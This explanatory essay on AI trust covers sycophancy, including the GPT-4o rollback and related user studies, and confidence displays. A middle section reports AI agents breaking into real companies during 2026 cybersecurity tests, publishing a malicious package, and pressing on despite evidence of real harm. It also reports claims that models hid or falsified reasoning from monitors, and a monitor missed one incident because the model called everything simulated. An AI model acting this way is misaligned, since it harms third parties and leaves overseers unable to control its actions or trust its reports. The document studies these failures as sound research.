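Sycophancy differs from an accidental mistake, such as giving a homeowner the wrong tax date, because the failure itself pleases the user. If an assistant tells the homeowner that she handled a quarrel with her neighbour well when she was at fault, she may trust it more than if it had been honest.

### How training on approval produces flattery

Companies train AI models partly on people's approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company behind ChatGPT does this. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals include whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

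Approval and accuracy diverge when users can't tell that an answer is wrong. Suppose a user is right about 70% of the things she asks an assistant to confirm, and she gives a thumbs-up whenever it agrees with her and a thumbs-down otherwise. An assistant that always agrees is right 70% of the time and gets 100% approval, while one that is always right gets 70% approval. Training on her ratings alone would favour the assistant that always agrees. Real users are less predictable, and OpenAI uses other signals, but how the signals are weighted matters.

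### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Users soon reported that the model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans (VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025)). On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions in response, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

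The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests had not revealed the model's sycophancy, and none of the tests that decided launches measured it. The model did well on standard sets of questions, and the few users who tried it before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' reactions. The user trial was misleading because sycophancy inflates approval.

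OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to give expert testers' impressions more weight. It also committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when users' ratings look good.

Users in the trial could like the update on average even though others found it absurd, because a minority with striking examples is enough to cause a public outcry. People could also compare the new version with the one they had used a few days earlier. The episode shows that some people notice strong sycophancy when it appears suddenly, but a user whose assistant has always been mildly flattering has no less flattering version to compare it with.

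### Advice about quarrels

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how common sycophancy was in 11 models. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

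They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the second, the researchers also told them that the reply came from a person or from an AI, although an AI had written all the replies. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a real dispute of their own with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the participants' behaviour as either reasonable or unreasonable.

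| Effect of a sycophantic reply, in points | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, human or AI source (801) | Own dispute (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right (1–7) | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends (1–7) | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability (0–7) | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity (0–7) | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
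| Likelihood of asking it again (1–7) | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those with a sycophantic adviser apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

Few participants seem to have recognised the sycophancy. They often described the sycophantic AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest". An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports that they mentioned objectivity about as often as people whose AI had disapproved of them. In the second experiment, sycophantic replies had more influence on participants who thought the adviser was objective. Participants who believed an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who believed a person had, but it influenced them just as much.

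These experiments compared a sycophantic AI with a critical one, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people feel less sure of themselves. Cheng and colleagues did not test a neutral AI, and they point out that neutral replies often came across as approval. In the third experiment, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

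### Agreement that looks unbiased

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found a similar blindness in political conversations. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes their three experiments. In the first, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control, one with a version that validated their views, one with a version that questioned their views, and one with a version given no special instructions. A fourth group discussed cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

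Brief conversations with validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. People consistently preferred the validating chatbots, though this may reflect enjoyment as much as trust. They saw these chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, although the researchers had made both biased.

A third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, separated the effects of the facts that chatbots offered from the effects of their validation. One-sided facts were the main reason attitudes became more extreme, and validation was the main reason people enjoyed the conversation. Removing validation from an assistant's replies could therefore make it less pleasant without making it less misleading.

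Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, used a mathematical model to show how true facts can mislead. In each round, a user states an opinion, and the chatbot looks up two facts and reports one. Each fact has a 60% chance of supporting the truth. If the user's opinion is false, an impartial chatbot that picks a fact at random will support it 40% of the time. A sycophantic one will support it whenever either fact does, which happens 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. A user who believes the chatbot is impartial assumes each fact was picked at random and can become almost certain of something false.

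Telling the simulated users that the chatbot might be sycophantic made such delusions rarer but did not eliminate them, even though the users reasoned perfectly. In another version of the model, chatbots could invent facts. Inventions that supported the user's opinion misled her more often than random ones, because her growing belief influenced what the chatbot told her next. Silent errors unrelated to her opinion do not reinforce themselves in this way.

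### Whether people notice milder sycophancy

A user can judge an assistant partly by counting how often it agrees with her, but mild sycophancy is hard to detect this way. Suppose she is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions and an honest assistant is right about 90%, with independent errors. They will agree 74% of the time. An assistant that always agrees should soon look suspicious, because an honest one would agree ten times in a row only about 5% of the time. But an assistant that gives in on half of their disagreements will agree 87% of the time, or on about nine questions in ten. An honest one would agree on at least nine in ten about 22% of the time, so she could easily attribute the result to chance.

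Recent models still tend to side with the user. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini on three sets of two-option questions in which a user had stated an opinion. Without special instructions, the model chose the user's side 72–80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. They also had a simulated user repeatedly press it to accept wrong answers. Without special instructions, 59.6% of its final answers were correct, compared with 81.9% when it was instructed to put accuracy first and 8.7% when it was instructed to put agreement first. The model did about equally well on neutral questions in every condition, so the instructions had changed how it responded to users rather than its underlying knowledge.

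The researchers then asked 200 people to discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of the model. On five-point scales, the accuracy-first version scored 3.73 for trust and 3.76 for satisfaction, while the ordinary version scored 4.26 and 4.41. Participants may have disliked the accuracy-first version's manner rather than its independence. More surprisingly, they did not rate the most sycophantic version significantly lower than the ordinary one. Each group had only about 50 people, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Still, participants showed no sign of the revulsion that users expressed at the GPT-4o update.

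People can evidently miss strong sycophancy when an AI agrees with them on a reasonable question. They may notice it more easily when the idea is absurd or the praise is servile. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which developed a questionnaire for rating AI responses, found that people's positive impressions of an AI were associated with the excitement component of sycophancy but not with the obsequiousness component.

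People who suspect sycophancy can test for it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) studied Reddit discussions and found that users compared answers from different AI systems and checked whether one system's answers were consistent. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites this study for the claim that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy as it happens. But people who complain about sycophancy on Reddit have already noticed it, so their posts are better evidence of how people detect it than of how often they do.

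The theory's third prediction was that people are less likely to notice failures that please them. Rathje and colleagues' experiments support it most directly, since people saw bias mainly when it went against their own views. However, political opinions can't be scored as right or wrong, and in Cheng and colleagues' imagined disputes the unwelcome reply matched the forum's verdict, so neither study compared welcome and unwelcome answers that were equally wrong. A stricter test would put the same mistake in a flattering answer and a critical one and count how many people noticed it in each.

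### Warmth and the decision to check

An assistant can also please people through its tone. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, each with an answer from a chatbot that was right half the time. Some participants saw plain answers, while others saw the same answers with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly ending. They could all search the web or ask another AI, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

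The chatbot's warmth had no significant effect on whether people checked its answers. Checking depended mostly on the person. Of the participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none, and those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check. But when the chatbot was wrong, participants had about twice the odds of choosing its answer if it was warm (p = 0.030). Only seven people mentioned its warmth when they explained how they decided whether to trust it.

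This result is tentative. Warmth did not significantly reduce the number of questions people got right, perhaps because many who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer chose another wrong one. The estimate also adjusts for participants' confidence and for how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot, both of which warmth could have changed. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a friendlier style did not change how much a sycophantic reply affected people's judgment of a dispute.

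Even if warmth does no harm by itself, tuning a model to be warm may have harmful side effects. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* cites research in which models tuned to be warm became more sycophantic and less reliable.

### Telling users about it

The simplest remedy is to warn people. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real dispute with a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. One group saw no label. The others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first said that the chatbot was AI, the second added that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

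The banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. The banner that warned of unjustified agreement lowered trust in the chatbot's integrity by 0.18 standard deviations and people's likelihood of returning by 0.15. It did not significantly change their belief that they were in the right (−0.08) or their willingness to make amends (+0.06). The plausible range for the change in belief extends to −0.19, so the warning may have helped slightly. Adding the harms to the warning worked no better. These results fit the prediction that general warnings change little.

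A more specific disclosure worked better against manipulation by a chatbot with a hidden incentive. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposed the chatbot's manipulative tactics. People who used it changed their beliefs significantly less than those who did not, and they rated the chatbot's good intentions lower, at 3.51 on average compared with 5.02. A similar interface for sycophancy would have to recognise unjustified agreement in a particular answer, which is difficult when the answer is about a quarrel and only the people involved know what happened.

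### Pleasant hazards and wanted agreement

Some physical hazards, such as arsenic in well water, come with a benefit, which tends to make people see less risk. But arsenic does not make the water taste better, so engineers can remove it without taking away anything people want from the well. Users like sycophancy itself, so a company that removes it may see its approval ratings fall even as its answers improve.

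The caesium in Goiânia is a closer match to sycophancy because its blue glow led the scrap dealer to share it with friends and relatives. Unlike the glow, though, sycophancy flatters people's judgment. It can also increase because people like it, when an assistant is trained on their approval, whereas admiration did not make the caesium glow brighter.

Not all agreement is a failure. An honest assistant agrees with users who are right, and contradicting them to seem independent would add errors. Some users also want support rather than an assessment. Noshin and colleagues found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often seek affirmation from AI. The researchers argue that eliminating it entirely may be a mistake. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* found that sycophancy overlaps with empathy, so trying to remove sycophancy could also reduce empathy.

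Someone who asks an AI for comfort and doesn't mistake it for an objective judgment may have perfectly calibrated trust, unlike the participants who called a sycophantic AI objective. But the comfort can still harm her. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that had the same instructions on tone, and found that sycophancy made dealing with other people less satisfying over time.

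## Concealed misbehaviour and public trust

A user who suspects an assistant of flattery can ask her question again without giving her opinion, but she has no such test for an AI system that breaks into another company's computers during a trial, or that leaves part of what it did out of its report. Ordinary users almost never see such conduct. They hear about it from the company that built the system, an outside tester, a victim or a journalist, so their trust depends on whether any of them looked, what they found and how much they disclosed.

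### How the break-ins of 2026 came to light

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, detected an intruder in its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack. The company did not know whose agent it was and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible.

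The announcement prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search the records of its own security tests. In these tests, a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude gained access to the systems of three real organisations. In one incident it published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real machines in about an hour.

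Anthropic found these incidents the day after it started looking and published them within a week. But the earliest dated from April, and neither of the two organisations it had managed to reach had noticed anything.

Irregular also tested other companies' models, and it says it notified all the relevant labs in late July. On 5 August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. In *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Gold quotes a spokesperson who blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, pointed out that The Information, a technology news site, had the story first. Google's case happened in May but became public only on 18 September, about seven weeks after Irregular's notice, when The Wall Street Journal reported it. According to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first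 known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), Google said Gemini had stopped each time it detected that it was inside a real company's system.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, separately discovered that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the intended scope of the institute's own test, in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model did this in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

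| Models | Who found the break-in | Public by | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's | Hugging Face, the victim | 16 July | Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI |
| Claude (three incidents) | Anthropic | 30 July | One published transcript, and an outside investigation |
| Claude Mythos 5 in British tests | UK AI Security Institute | 4 August | The institute ran the tests itself |
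| Meta's Muse Spark | Probably Irregular or Anthropic | 5 August | A company statement, with a fuller account promised |
| Claude (fourth incident) | Anthropic | 9 September | The same outside investigation |
| Google's Gemini | Probably Irregular or Anthropic | 18 September | Statements by Google and Irregular |

Most of these discoveries happened because one victim, Hugging Face, noticed an intruder. If it hadn't, Anthropic might not have searched until much later, and Irregular might not have alerted the other labs. Victims need time to fix their systems, so some delay in publishing is reasonable, but most of the delay in Anthropic's cases came before anyone had discovered the incidents.

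### Unnoticed is not the same as hidden

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined the three incidents from July and a fourth, and found that Claude had not tried to conceal evidence of its actions in any of them. The models left full records of what they did, but for months nobody read them closely enough.

The fourth incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search missed it. Staff found it in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A computer scan picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the search found nothing else as serious. Outsiders therefore have to trust both the company and its model to believe that the list of incidents is complete.

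Experts can misread a record without incidents just as users do. In its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It added that weeks of public use without major incidents had made it more confident. By then, an early version of that model had broken into outside systems during a test, and nobody knew. METR's statement was accurate because it was about public use. Still, the absence of known incidents is weak evidence when few people are looking for them, as it is for the homeowner who has never checked an answer.

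### First accounts and later corrections

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It said Claude had attacked real companies because Claude believed they were part of the simulation. By September, Anthropic thought instead that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued their task recklessly. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

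The company had reached this view by experiment. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model that saw the same computer output without the history were much more likely to conclude that it came from a real system. Mythos 5 was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer. This is some reason to doubt a model's account of itself, even though Mythos 5 had not hidden what it did.

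A member of the public who read only the July report would have been too reassured. Anthropic had chosen to speak before its analysis was complete. The first official statements about the accident at Three Mile Island also made it sound less serious than it was. Anthropic's correction is a reason to trust its later reports more, since the company had little to gain by making its model look worse. But it is also a reason to treat any company's first account as provisional.

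### What outsiders could verify

Outsiders could verify most when they had access to the company's records and staff. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on six days that two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent at OpenAI. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. According to The Decoder, METR says that a full investigation could take weeks or months because it has to establish whether the agents deceived anyone, whether training caused the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. Anthropic gave METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, and let its employees share confidential information.

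Anthropic also released the full transcript of the software-package incident, so anyone can check its reading of that case. Its later disclosures are harder to check. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic withheld much of the detail, including the names of the organisations, some of them American government agencies, to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is a good reason, but readers have only Anthropic's word that the cases did little harm.

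Even the published numbers are difficult to use, because they don't measure the chance that an assistant will misbehave while helping a homeowner with her taxes. Claude broke into real systems in about one in 23,500 of the runs that Anthropic first searched, but took unsanctioned actions in 21% of the British institute's runs. The institute tested one model on one exercise with internet access, while most of the runs in Anthropic's search probably had none.

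Evidence from unnamed employees is the hardest for outsiders to verify. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some sources said the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or written a false version of it for the people monitoring them, which would fully count as concealed misbehaviour. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company may slow down or hold back.

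With so many sources, the worry is unlikely to be confined to a few people. But employees who talk to a reporter are probably more worried than their colleagues, and a reader can't inspect the models or the test results. Mills also reports that insiders disagree about whether the problem can be fixed. A user can reasonably conclude that people with access are seriously concerned, but can't tell how often the models conceal anything.

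### Whether people or instruments can catch it

Users are unlikely to do much better on their own. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, students without feedback were about as likely to follow a model that argued for wrong answers as one that was always right. This measures how often people resist steering, but a person can suspect an argument and still give in to it. There is little evidence on how often people recognise that a model is deliberately steering them. To measure this, researchers could give some participants an honest assistant and others one with a hidden aim, then ask everyone which kind they had. They would also need to count false accusations against the honest assistant, since someone who suspects every assistant would catch all the dishonest ones.

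AI companies have better tools for detecting misbehaviour than their users do. The simplest monitors read what a model writes, including the reasoning it produces before it acts. Anthropic tested new monitors of this type on its three main incidents, and they caught two. They missed the one involving the software package because the model had written that everything was simulated and the monitor treated this as true. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen, however, caught such behaviour reliably. None of these monitors was in use during the original tests, and Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

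Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic, which studies what happens inside a model as it works, can now translate some of this internal activity into text. Anthropic uses such tools in the monitors it runs on its products, but the team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

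Unlike a household carbon monoxide alarm, even a perfect monitor of this kind would alert only the company. The public would benefit if the company fixed the problem, as American water customers probably benefited when suppliers had to publish their violations. But the monitor would bring users' trust into line with the risk only if the company published what it found and users heard of it, believed it and knew what to do differently. Each of these steps can fail, as it can with a well-water test.

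### Worry in surveys and reliance in practice

Most Americans already say they are worried about AI. In an October poll reported in AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026).

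People also use AI for things that matter to them. In the AP-NORC poll, 21% had used or planned to use it to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the midterm elections. They may not be the same people who worry about AI, and a person can consistently fear what AI might become while asking it about a ballot measure today. But their use of AI means that general alarm is a poor guide to reliance, just as concern about toxic waste did not lead Americans to test their homes for radon.

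Academic AI experts are less worried about AI than the public is. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate short statements about what AI might do, with each person judging 15 of the 71 statements. The experts expected more of these developments to happen, but saw lower risks and greater benefits in them. In the older surveys of hazards, experts' ratings followed the number of deaths each hazard caused. There is no comparable count for AI, so the experts' optimism is not evidence that the public is wrong. The experts also answered before the 2026 disclosures, and few are likely to have worked with the unreleased models that worry the employees in the Axios report.

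An earlier survey suggests why worry might not reduce use. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, had 1,100 Germans rate the same 71 statements. Perceived risk and benefit together explained 96.4% of the variation in how positively people valued the scenarios, with benefit weighted more heavily (0.71) than risk (−0.50). If these weights described cause and effect, a rise of about 0.7 standard deviations in perceived benefit would cancel out a rise of one standard deviation in perceived risk. But people may rate a scenario's benefits higher because they already like it. The survey also measured opinions about AI's future, so it can't show whether anyone would stop using an assistant.

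How often people check is more direct evidence of their trust, and it varies widely. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, some people looked up every question and about a third looked up none. But checking facts offers little protection against concealed misbehaviour. A homeowner who asks an AI agent to file her tax appeal can confirm the deadline with the tax office and still not know what else the agent did while it was logged in to her account.

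### Whether disclosure changes trust

There is hardly any evidence on whether reports like those of 2026 change people's trust. The two American polls were taken after the first disclosures, but a single poll cannot separate the effect of the news from worries people already had. In the closest experiments, on warnings about sycophancy and on an interface that exposed manipulation, participants were told about the chatbot they were using, so neither experiment tested what people do when they learn that a company's model has misbehaved somewhere else.

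The theory's fourth prediction, that disclosures involving blame or intent can make people reject even correct outputs, therefore remains untested for AI. To test it, researchers could show a true account of one of the break-ins to a random half of a group of users, then ask all the users to accept or reject answers known to be right or wrong. If those who read the account rejected more wrong answers than the other half did, but no more right ones, the disclosure would have improved their calibration. If they also rejected more right answers, they would have overcorrected.

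How much trust a user should withdraw depends on what they ask the system to do. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its four incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The break-ins therefore give a user little reason to doubt a tax date, but more reason to limit what an agent can do unsupervised. The form that Claude wrongly submitted is closer to what a homeowner might delegate. Trust should also depend on the model version. When Anthropic recreated part of the software-package incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

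Users could easily misinterpret the number of incidents a company discloses, because it depends partly on how much the company searches for them. Anthropic has published more incidents than Google or Meta, but it has also described a search of hundreds of millions of transcripts. If people trust a company less for every incident it reports, they will reward companies for searching less.

### What the new laws require

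American states have begun to require some of this disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

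A short reporting deadline would have made little difference to Claude's fourth incident, which went unnoticed for about seven months, because a company can't report what it hasn't found. A duty to report only known failures may even discourage companies from looking for them, just as a duty to disclose known radon can discourage people selling a house from testing for it. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor could look for failures that the company has missed or would rather not find, if it gets the kind of access that METR had.

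Nobody has tested whether these laws affect trust or reliance. Comparing states will not settle it, because people in Texas use the same models as people in New York and can read the safety frameworks that companies publish under New York's law. Researchers would learn more by following the same users over time, starting before the first audits come out, and using questions whose answers the researchers know.

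## Trials of confidence scores, warnings and feedback for AI users

Even when a disclosure law makes a company publish what it knows about its models, a homeowner reading an AI's answer about her tax bill still has to decide whether to believe it. Designers have tried to help users by adding confidence scores, warnings or lists of sources to answers, or by changing the steps they go through before accepting an answer.

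Such a remedy should be judged by how often people follow right advice as well as how often they follow wrong advice. If they follow wrong advice less often and right advice as often as before, they have become better at telling the two apart. If both rates fall equally, they have become more wary of all advice, and under-reliance has replaced over-reliance. If an assistant is right 92% of the time and a remedy makes people reject an extra ten percentage points of both right and wrong advice, then for every 100 answers they avoid less than one error and reject about nine more right answers. That may still be worthwhile if errors are serious and rejecting an answer only leads to a quick check. But in many trials the AI is wrong half the time, which makes general caution look more useful than it would be with a good assistant.

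Experience with physical hazards suggests other questions about a remedy, such as whether it concerns the specific answer the AI gave, who issues it and whether the user can act on it.

| Remedy | Concerns this answer? | Where it comes from | What the user still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score or highlighting | Yes | Usually the model itself | Find a better answer when confidence is low |
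| General disclaimer | No | The company | Decide which answers to check |
| Explanation | Yes | The model itself | Find the flaw |
| Sources | Yes | Outside authors, but the AI selects them | Open and read them |
| Answering first | Yes | The user | Decide who is right when the answers differ |
| Display of agreement | Yes | A comparison of two answers | Judge whether they are independent |
| Feedback or spot checks | Only the answers checked | An outside source | Apply the record to the next answer |

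### Confidence scores

A confidence score lets a user accept high-scoring answers and check the rest. Researchers call a score well calibrated if, for example, nine in ten of the answers marked 90% are right. A useful score also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time could mark every answer 70% and be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help anyone find the errors.

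Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. Participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's suggestion labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and then answered again. The AI was right on ten puzzles. The label matched the suggestion's accuracy on eight puzzles (high confidence for a right answer or low confidence for a wrong one), was reversed on seven, and was medium on five.

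Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with suitable labels but by only two on those with misleading ones. The over-reliance score was the number of times people abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one, divided by the number of times they kept it. It was 0.14 when the wrong suggestion had a low-confidence label and 0.46 when it had a high-confidence one. The equivalent score for under-reliance, or rejecting right suggestions, was about 0.5 with a high-confidence label and about 6 with a low-confidence one. Misleading labels therefore increased both mistakes, especially under-reliance.

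Participants rated suggestions with misleading labels slightly less useful, so Fregosi and colleagues suggest that they may have sensed when a label was misleading. But the results mostly fit the simpler explanation that people did what the label implied. The labels that the researchers call well calibrated separated right suggestions from wrong ones perfectly. No real score does that, so the 20-point gain is closer to the most a score could achieve than to what a real one would. The two kinds of label also appeared on different puzzles, which may explain some of the difference.

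The study had no group without labels, so it doesn't directly show that a bad score is worse than none, but it could be. Suppose an assistant gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a user who sees no scores accepts every answer. If the assistant adds scores, it marks 40 of its right answers and 15 of its wrong ones as high confidence, and the other 45 as low. A user who replaces the low-confidence answers with her own, which are right half the time, ends up with about 62 right answers instead of 80, because 40 of the 45 answers she replaced were right. A carbon monoxide alarm with a dead sensor does similar harm if the household would have been more careful without it.

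Companies may also be tempted to make their models sound confident. Participants rated high-confidence suggestions 2.48 out of 4 for usefulness and low-confidence ones 1.87. Training a model on ratings like these could reward it for overstating its confidence, much as training on thumbs-up ratings can reward flattery.

Some researchers think a distorted confidence score can help. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which exaggerating an AI's confidence sometimes made people more accurate, because people interpret probabilities poorly. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 300 people estimated the probability that an image belonged to a category. They practised with feedback, then saw an AI's predictions, and finally judged images without help. Seeing the AI's overly cautious scores improved their own estimates. This could happen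 if people start out overconfident and a cautious example restrains them. But making better estimates themselves doesn't mean they know when to rely on the AI.

Users also do worse after they notice distorted confidence scores. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people bet up to ten cents on whether each of an AI's 60 answers was right. Participants saw the AI's stated confidence before betting and learned the result afterwards. For one group, the AI gave five confidently wrong answers after the first ten questions and then went back to normal. This group earned about 4.0 cents a question from then on, compared with 5.2 for people who had only seen accurate scores.

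By the last 20 questions, the group that had seen five confidently wrong answers had recovered most of its ability to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, judging correctly 90% of the time compared with 92% for the others. But they still bet less, an average of 5.3 cents compared with 6.8. A single confidently wrong answer had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. These participants could lose trust because they learned whether each answer was right, and without that feedback the five confident errors would have looked like the AI's best answers.

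### Doubt in words and highlighted passages

A model can also express doubt in ordinary language. According to Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Kim, Liao and colleagues found in *I'm Not Sure, But* that the phrase "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers. An impersonal phrase about there being uncertainty worked less well, although both phrases express much the same doubt. Phrases that have nothing to do with accuracy also affect reliance. *REL-A.I* (2025) reports that people relied 30% more on answers that began with a phrase such as "I'm happy to help!"

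One answer can contain both a fact and a guess, so Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether it helps to show people which parts are uncertain. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from a language model, half of which were wrong. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the words the model had been least sure of. Everyone could follow links and search the web.

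None of the displays made people more accurate. People who saw no display got 66% of final answers right, compared with 62–65% in the other groups. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often. They accepted 89% of its right answers and 57% of its wrong ones, compared with 83% and 52% in the group without a display. Scores for each reasoning step left agreement unchanged but reduced web searches from 34% of questions to 25%. One participant in that group explained that the AI had already summarised all the key information. People seem to have relied on the scores instead of checking outside sources, although the model had produced the scores itself.

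Part of the problem is that the shading shows how likely the model was to choose each word, which can be low even when the fact is not in doubt. The shading might flag "deadline" because "due date" was almost as likely, which would be a false alarm, and then leave a wrong date unmarked because the model gave it a high probability, which would be a miss. A gas company sets the strength of its odorant by the concentration at which gas becomes dangerous, but word probabilities are not tied to the harm an error would do.

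Shading doubtful text doesn't always increase agreement with the AI. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports a trial in which shading made people follow less of the AI's advice on logic questions. Villavicencio and colleagues let users choose how doubtful a word had to be before the program shaded it, and perhaps some took the unshaded text to be safe. Designers can't assume that marking doubt makes people cautious.

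### Disclaimers

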